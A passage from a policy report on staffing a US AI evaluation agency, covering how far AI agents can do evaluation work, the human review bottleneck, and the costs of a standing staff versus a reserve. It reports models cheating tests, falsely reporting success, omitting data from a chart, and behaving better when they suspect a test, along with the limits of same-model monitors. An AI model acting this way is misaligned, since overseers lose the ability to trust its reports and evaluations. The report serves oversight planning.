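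Agents also have Brooks's problem with large teams. When Anthropic had Claude agents write a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the early teams soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a shared platform that mapped which theorems depended on which. Human teams also need such a map, but an agency that has built one for its agents can give it to a hundred new agents the same day.

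### Judgements without a checker

The table compares four of these projects with METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, in which three investigators used copies of an OpenAI model to read transcripts. The headcount for each project is its number of named authors, which is only a rough measure of labour.

| Project | People | Time | Human comparison | Check on the agents' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
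| Weak-to-strong training | 5 | 5 days | two researchers, 7 days | score on hidden answers |
| Ten kinds of bad behaviour | 3 | up to 48 hours each | 28 researchers, up to 8 hours each | scores on several tests |
| 123 software libraries | 15 | a few weeks | none | proof checker |
| MIT's teaching kernel | 2 | 102 days | none (seL4 took 20 person-years) | proof checker |
| METR's inquiry | 3 | 4 weeks | none | the investigators' own reading |

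Assessing a new model is mostly like the work in the last row of the table, because a proof checker cannot show whether a model is hiding an ability or whether its good behaviour in the laboratory will continue outside. No published experiment seems to have had human newcomers and AI agents assess the same unfamiliar model, so the evidence is mainly arguments and a few cases.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at UK AISI, considers tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what a test result implies about behaviour in real use and combining several pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumptions. The paper argues that AI mistakes on such tasks will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss, because training rewards a model for work that looks right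 to people.

Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from the companies' own evaluations. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. However, METR's investigators were slow to notice that their AI helper had left data out of a chart.

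A trustworthy score also saves reading time. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues proposed 1,601 methods and wrote a short paper on each, but the researchers could concentrate on the ten winners. Without such a score, somebody would have had to read all the papers, which would have taken one person about five months at half an hour each.

### When review cannot keep up

The best measurement of human review as a bottleneck comes from software security. Claude models search open-source software for flaws, and six outside firms check the findings before anyone reports them to the software's maintainers. On 2 November 2026, a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and found 94.2 percent of those valid. In an earlier update, Anthropic reported 90.6 percent for the more serious flaws. Most of the candidates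 were still waiting for human review, which Anthropic calls "the rate limiting step".

Anthropic eased the shortage by sending 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without the independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. The backlog then moved to the maintainers, who had received 5,087 reports and were known to have fixed 629 of the flaws. That number will rise because fixes take time, but flaws were clearly not being fixed as fast as they were found. An evaluation agency could similarly send ministers more warnings in a week than they can act on.

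A simple formula shows how many agents one expert can supervise. Suppose each agent finishes p results a day, the expert checks a share q of them, each check takes c hours, and the expert has h hours a day for checking. The expert can then keep up with

h / (p × q × c) agents.

If an agent finishes three results a day, each result takes an hour to check, and an expert can spend six hours a day checking, one expert can supervise two agents. The 20 experts in the running example could supervise 40 agents, the same as the number of human fillers they would have trained, and would have no time for anything else. These numbers are invented, but buying more computing would only add unchecked work without increasing the number of agents the experts can supervise.

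Checking one result in ten would let the same experts supervise 400 agents. Sampling measures the error rate well but misses most individual errors. If 5.8 percent of results are wrong, as among the flaws the firms reviewed, 1,000 results contain 58 mistakes, and the sample would miss about 52 of them. A false bug report is tolerable because it wastes only an afternoon of a maintainer's time, but a false finding that a model cannot help make a pathogen is much worse, so the agency would have to check every result of that kind.

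### Forty copies of one opinion

A second AI system can do some of the checking, but it may miss the same problems as the first. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code before each run and reviewed suspected cheating afterwards. It confirmed cheating in 2.4 percent of cases. The true rate could be higher because the model was judging copies of itself, although the researchers think their agents were not trying hard to hide anything.

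Averaging many copies helps less than it seems to. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average of n copies is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent opinions.

If the correlation between copies is 0.5, 40 copies are equivalent to just under two independent ones, and a million copies would be equivalent to no more than two. The correlation for real evaluations is unknown, but agents that share a model tend to approach problems in similar ways. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on flattery, 98 percent of the methods they proposed used the same basic technique.

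Shared flaws are most serious when the AI helper belongs to the same family as the model under test, because a fault from their common training could make one model misbehave and the other fail to flag it. Using another company's model should reduce this risk but would not remove it, because the companies train on much of the same text. Human evaluators share biases too, but those from different fields, such as biology and hacking, at least learned their skills from different people.

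### Models that suspect a test

Models often identify their situation as a likely test, and a model that behaves better when it does so will look safer than it is. Using extra AI agents to run more tests does not solve this, because tests that all look artificial mostly measure how the model behaves when it detects signs of being observed.

AI staff could make the tests easier to recognise. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. They add that models can detect subtle clues to who wrote a text, which a human reviewer might not think to look for. But agents can also write far more varied scenarios than a small team of people could. Chen and colleagues suggest having agents turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into realistic tests that are hard to recognise. In their work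 on larger models, they rejected any training method that made a model more suspicious of tests.

An agency might test its AI agents on old assessments in a quiet year and find them honest and thorough, but they may have behaved that way because they recognised the test. The agency should keep checking them as thoroughly once the real work begins, even though it will then have the fewest people available to do so.

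### Whose models the government would use

An agency that uses AI systems as extra staff also depends on whoever supplies them. CISA waited weeks for access to Mythos, and METR's inquiry relied on free use of OpenAI's model, worth about 4 percent of CAISI's annual allocation. A company under investigation might be less willing to provide free use, and if the agency runs its queries on the company's computers, the company could see what the investigators are looking for.

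An older model may be good enough for part of the work. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was working towards the same kind of audit that graded its work. The two models also scored only two points apart on a common index, at 156 and 158. After a real capability jump, the older model would be further behind and might not understand what the new model was doing.

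An agency should arrange access to strong models from at least two companies before it needs them. The contracts should guarantee an amount of computing power, because OpenAI reportedly did not give its safety team the 20 percent it had pledged. The agency could also keep a model that anyone can download and run it on its own machines. Such a model would probably be weaker, but no company could withdraw it in the middle of an investigation.

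### A core that specifies and checks

Agents can take over most of the work that the human plan gave to beginners, such as running fixed tests and doing the first reading of transcripts. The eight surplus experts in the running example would then have less teaching to do. In quiet years they could write tests whose results a machine can verify, and in a crisis they could check the agents' work. Cyber evaluation is already well suited to this, because a program can check whether a model retrieved a hidden piece of data. Even there, a person had to recognize that Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower proved little.

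This would also change whom the agency hires. It would want people who can turn a vague worry into a precise question, and who are stubborn enough to read the transcript even when a fluent summary seems complete. The human reserve could be smaller but would have to be more senior, since a beginner adds little to a team that is short of people to check the work. Specialists such as biologists would still be worth calling up for their judgement.

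The agency would still need some trainers. Evaluators learn to distrust a summary by reading many transcripts themselves, and if agents do all of that reading, nobody will be able to replace the current experts when they leave. Junior staff should keep reading a share of the transcripts without seeing the agents' conclusions, even though this is slower.

The agency also needs to know how good its checkers are, which it could test by planting known errors in the agents' work and counting how many the checkers find. If they find six out of ten, they are probably missing about four in ten real errors of the same kind, and the agency should slow the agents down before buying more.

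## What a cadre costs compared with a standing staff

Even if AI agents take over the routine work, an evaluation agency still has to pay experts to direct and check them. It can employ those experts all year or keep a small core and a reserve, and the choice depends partly on cost. The most detailed public figures are for CAISI.

### The price of one evaluator

IFP estimated that a fully equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year and a limited one $26 million, compared with the roughly $15 million CAISI had in 2026. It based these estimates partly on talks with people at leading evaluation organisations. The limited centre would run core tests for the most serious dangers on new American and foreign models. The fully equipped centre could run a wider set of tests more often and work closely with the intelligence agencies.

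IFP based its figure of $350,000 a year per technical employee on the top ordinary federal salary in Washington, about $195,000. It multiplied this by 1.8, roughly the ratio of NIST's internal running costs to its salaries. It then added 10 percent for other overheads, and increased the resulting total by 10 percent for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. This brings the cost per employee to about $450,000, so $84 million would support about 185 people. IFP used the same salary for everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

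The computing share looks low, at about $31,000 per employee a year. METR's three investigators each used about $130,000 worth of OpenAI's models in four weeks, so an agency that relied on AI agents all year would need a much larger computing budget.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $16 million for 34 new CAISI posts, or about $470,000 per post, which is close to IFP's figure. But the new salaries average only $146,000, a quarter less than IFP assumed, and a senior specialist in cyberattack would earn at most $169,000. Pay and benefits account for less than a third of the increase, and much of the rest would go to research contracts, equipment and other services. NIST expects to fill the posts gradually, so they would provide only 25 person-years of work in the first year.

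With the extra money, NIST plans to publish eight test reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year from 2029 instead of five. That works out to about $4 million per additional report in 2027 and $2.3 million from 2029, though the money would also pay for research. Twelve reports a year is still a modest target, since Google alone released four models in seven weeks.

### What Congress has offered

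The White House requested $27 million for CAISI for 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the figure as $28 million. The extra million seems to be an inflation adjustment for NIST's whole AI programme.

Until Congress agrees on a budget for the 2027 financial year, which began in October, CAISI probably has about a third less money than it had last year. The loan that raised the centre's 2026 funding from $10 million to $15 million covered only 2025 and 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five funding bills on 12 November, including the one that covers NIST. A week later, the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported that funding levels were still unsettled and that the stopgap law keeping agencies open would expire on 11 December.

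A House bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that the House Appropriations Committee had set a ceiling of $20 million. Obernolte admitted that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. That cap could limit a standing staff even if Congress provided the money.

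### Britain and a larger American plan

Whole organisations cost more per expert than salaries alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

| Body or plan | Cost per year | Staff | Cost per person |
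|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI expansion, as NIST requested | $16 million | 34 posts of all kinds | $0.47 million |
| IFP's equipped centre | $84 million | about 150 technical and policy staff | $0.56 million |
| UK AISI | £66 million (about $85 million) | more than 100 technical staff | up to $0.85 million |
| Federation of American Scientists' plan | $67–155 million | 80–150 technical staff | $0.8–1.0 million |

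The figures for IFP's centre and for cost per person are calculated from the published totals. UK AISI's cost per person includes its research grants but not the Treasury's extra £120 million. IFP calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. That comparison is not very useful, because a larger government doesn't have more models to test.

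The set-up cost in the Federation of American Scientists' plan comes largely from secure computing. Some tests require a full copy of a model, which a foreign state might try to steal. The new site would need perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, which is few by industry standards, but stronger protection than any existing data centre offers. The Federation suggests borrowing classified facilities from the Energy Department's laboratories until the site is ready. It also suggests looking at a federal pilot scheme for a national computing reserve, which could supply extra capacity in a crisis.

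### An illustrative comparison

If an agency wants 100 evaluators at the height of a crisis, keeping all 100 on staff costs $35 million a year at IFP's figure of $350,000 per person. A core of 20 costs $7 million, and ten days' training for 80 reservists adds about $1.3 million, so a year without a crisis costs about $8.3 million.

Calling up all 80 reservists costs about $2.3 million a month at government pay rates. At those rates, the reserve is cheaper than a standing staff until the reservists have served about 11 months of the year. If the agency has to pay each of them $1 million a year, which is closer to what AI companies offer, a month costs $6.7 million and the reserve becomes more expensive after about four months.

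A working reserve has other costs. Two organisers would add $0.7 million a year, and a retainer of $20,000 for each reservist would add $1.6 million. If a fifth of the people leave each year, clearances for their replacements cost roughly $0.1 million under either plan. The table includes all these costs.

| Months of call-up in the year | Standing staff of 100 | Core and reserve, government rates | Core and reserve, $1 million a year each |
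|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $35.1 million | $10.7 million | $10.7 million |
| 2 | $35.1 million | $15.3 million | $24.0 million |
| 4 | $35.1 million | $20.0 million | $37.3 million |
| 8 | $35.1 million | $29.3 million | $64.0 million |
| 12 | $35.1 million | $38.7 million | $90.7 million |

At government rates, a call-up would reach its legal limit before the reserve became more expensive than a standing staff. The 130-day limit on Special Government Employees comes to about six months, and the reserve remains cheaper for more than ten. Contractors have no such limit but charge market prices, so an agency that relies on standby contracts should use the four-month threshold.

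Both plans need secure computing, which makes the reserve's saving a smaller share of the total cost. Spreading the middle of the Federation's range for set-up costs over ten years adds about $21.5 million a year to each plan. In a quiet year, the reserve would still save $24 million, but the core and reserve together would cost 57 percent as much as the standing staff, instead of 30 percent.

An agency can also combine permanent staff with a reserve. Suppose it has year-round work for 40 evaluators, six months of work for another 20, and two months of work for another 40. At market pay, it should employ 60 people permanently and keep 40 in reserve, while at government rates it should employ only 40 permanently and keep 60 in reserve.

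### When soldiers in reserve stop being cheaper

The cost of military reserves also depends on how much they are used. RAND's *Rethinking the Reserves* (2008) compared the costs of reservists and full-time soldiers during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when the Pentagon expected to call reservists up as often as one year in six, rather than less than once in a generation as before. Reserves were usually cheaper under the rotation policy of the time. But they would cost nearly as much as full-time forces, or more, if the next war that used reserves heavily also worked full-time forces as hard as these wars did.

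The likely reason is that when full-time soldiers deploy often, their pay is spread over more months of active operations. Evaluators don't need long rests between tours, so a busy permanent evaluator's pay would be spread over even more months of active work. A reserve can also lose its savings if its core grows, as the National Guard's cadre divisions did when the Army added thousands of people to each.

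### Costs outside the agency's budget

In a year with one four-month call-up at government rates, the example core and reserve cost $20 million and the standing staff costs $35.1 million. But the standing staff provides 1,200 expert-months of work, while the core and reserve provide about 510, even if every reservist is a former evaluator who needs only a half-month refresher. An expert-month costs $29,000 from the standing staff and $39,000 from the core and reserve. If reservists do half as much work as permanent evaluators, an expert-month from the core and reserve costs $54,000.

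The refresher also comes when ministers most want results. With four reservists for each permanent expert, teaching could take up all of the core's time for the first two weeks of the crisis. The agency could run refreshers in smaller groups, but some reservists would then start later.

Refusals add to the cost. If 43 percent of reservists decline, as FEMA's did for Hurricane Irma, the agency needs 140 people on its list to get 80. Training, clearing and retaining the extra 60 would cost about $2.2 million a year.

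The reserve costs the government little partly because employers bear a larger cost. If companies value each evaluator's work at $1 million a year, lending 80 evaluators for four months costs them about $27 million of work. The government would pay only $9.3 million for that work.

### The case for funding a standing staff

A standing staff costs very little for a national government. IFP notes that the $84 million for an equipped centre is about the price of one F-35 fighter and less than the Pentagon spends in an hour. The $24 million that the example reserve saves in a quiet year equals about 15 minutes of Pentagon spending. A larger permanent staff would be worth the extra money if it lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by just one in 4,000.

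Permanent evaluators would also have plenty to do. CAISI is far from testing every important model, and IFP says that work on backdoors and on resistance to attack could use many more people before returns fell much, because these problems are unsolved. People who test models all year stay in practice and know whom to call at each company. They answer to no other employer and can start work without anyone declaring an emergency. IFP considers borrowed staff a piecemeal solution that would not be enough even for a limited centre.

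Britain's experience supports this view. Transformer noted in July that documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about their new models listed several vulnerabilities found by the much larger UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Talent is unlikely to explain the difference, because CAISI has very good people, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. Size is a plausible explanation, although UK AISI also has closer links with the rest of its government.

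More staff would not give CAISI more authority. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government took it offline, but that its findings had little apparent effect on the decision. A reserve would lack authority too, so this is a reason to fix CAISI's legal position rather than to prefer part-time staff.

The better objections to a standing staff are that it would be hard to recruit and easy to cut. NIST plans to offer salaries well below those at AI companies, and a government can dismiss 100 permanent employees more easily than it can dismiss cadre members who have other jobs. The White House's funding request also would not pay for 100 people. But a standing staff is better on cost and quality of work if evaluators have useful work for most of the year, and CAISI's current backlog of untested models suggests that they would.

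### What $27 million could buy

If Congress granted the full request, CAISI could employ about 59 permanent staff at IFP's full-cost figure of roughly $450,000 each. For the same money, it could employ 40 permanent staff for $18.2 million, keep 80 reservists for $3.7 million, and use the remaining $5 million for a two-month call-up at government rates.

During the two-month call-up, the 40 employees and 80 former evaluators would do about 60 percent more work than a permanent staff of 59, if the former evaluators were as productive as the employees after their refresher. In a year without a call-up, the 40 employees would do about a third less work than the staff of 59.

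CAISI would also have to save the call-up money through quiet years. NIST's research account carried $81 million of unspent funds into 2026, so this seems possible, but a small agency's unspent money is easy to cut. IFP suggests paying for surge capacity from a Commerce Department fund that typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. A four-month call-up of all 80 reservists at government rates would probably fit within that fund. At $1 million a year per reservist, the same call-up could take most of the money.
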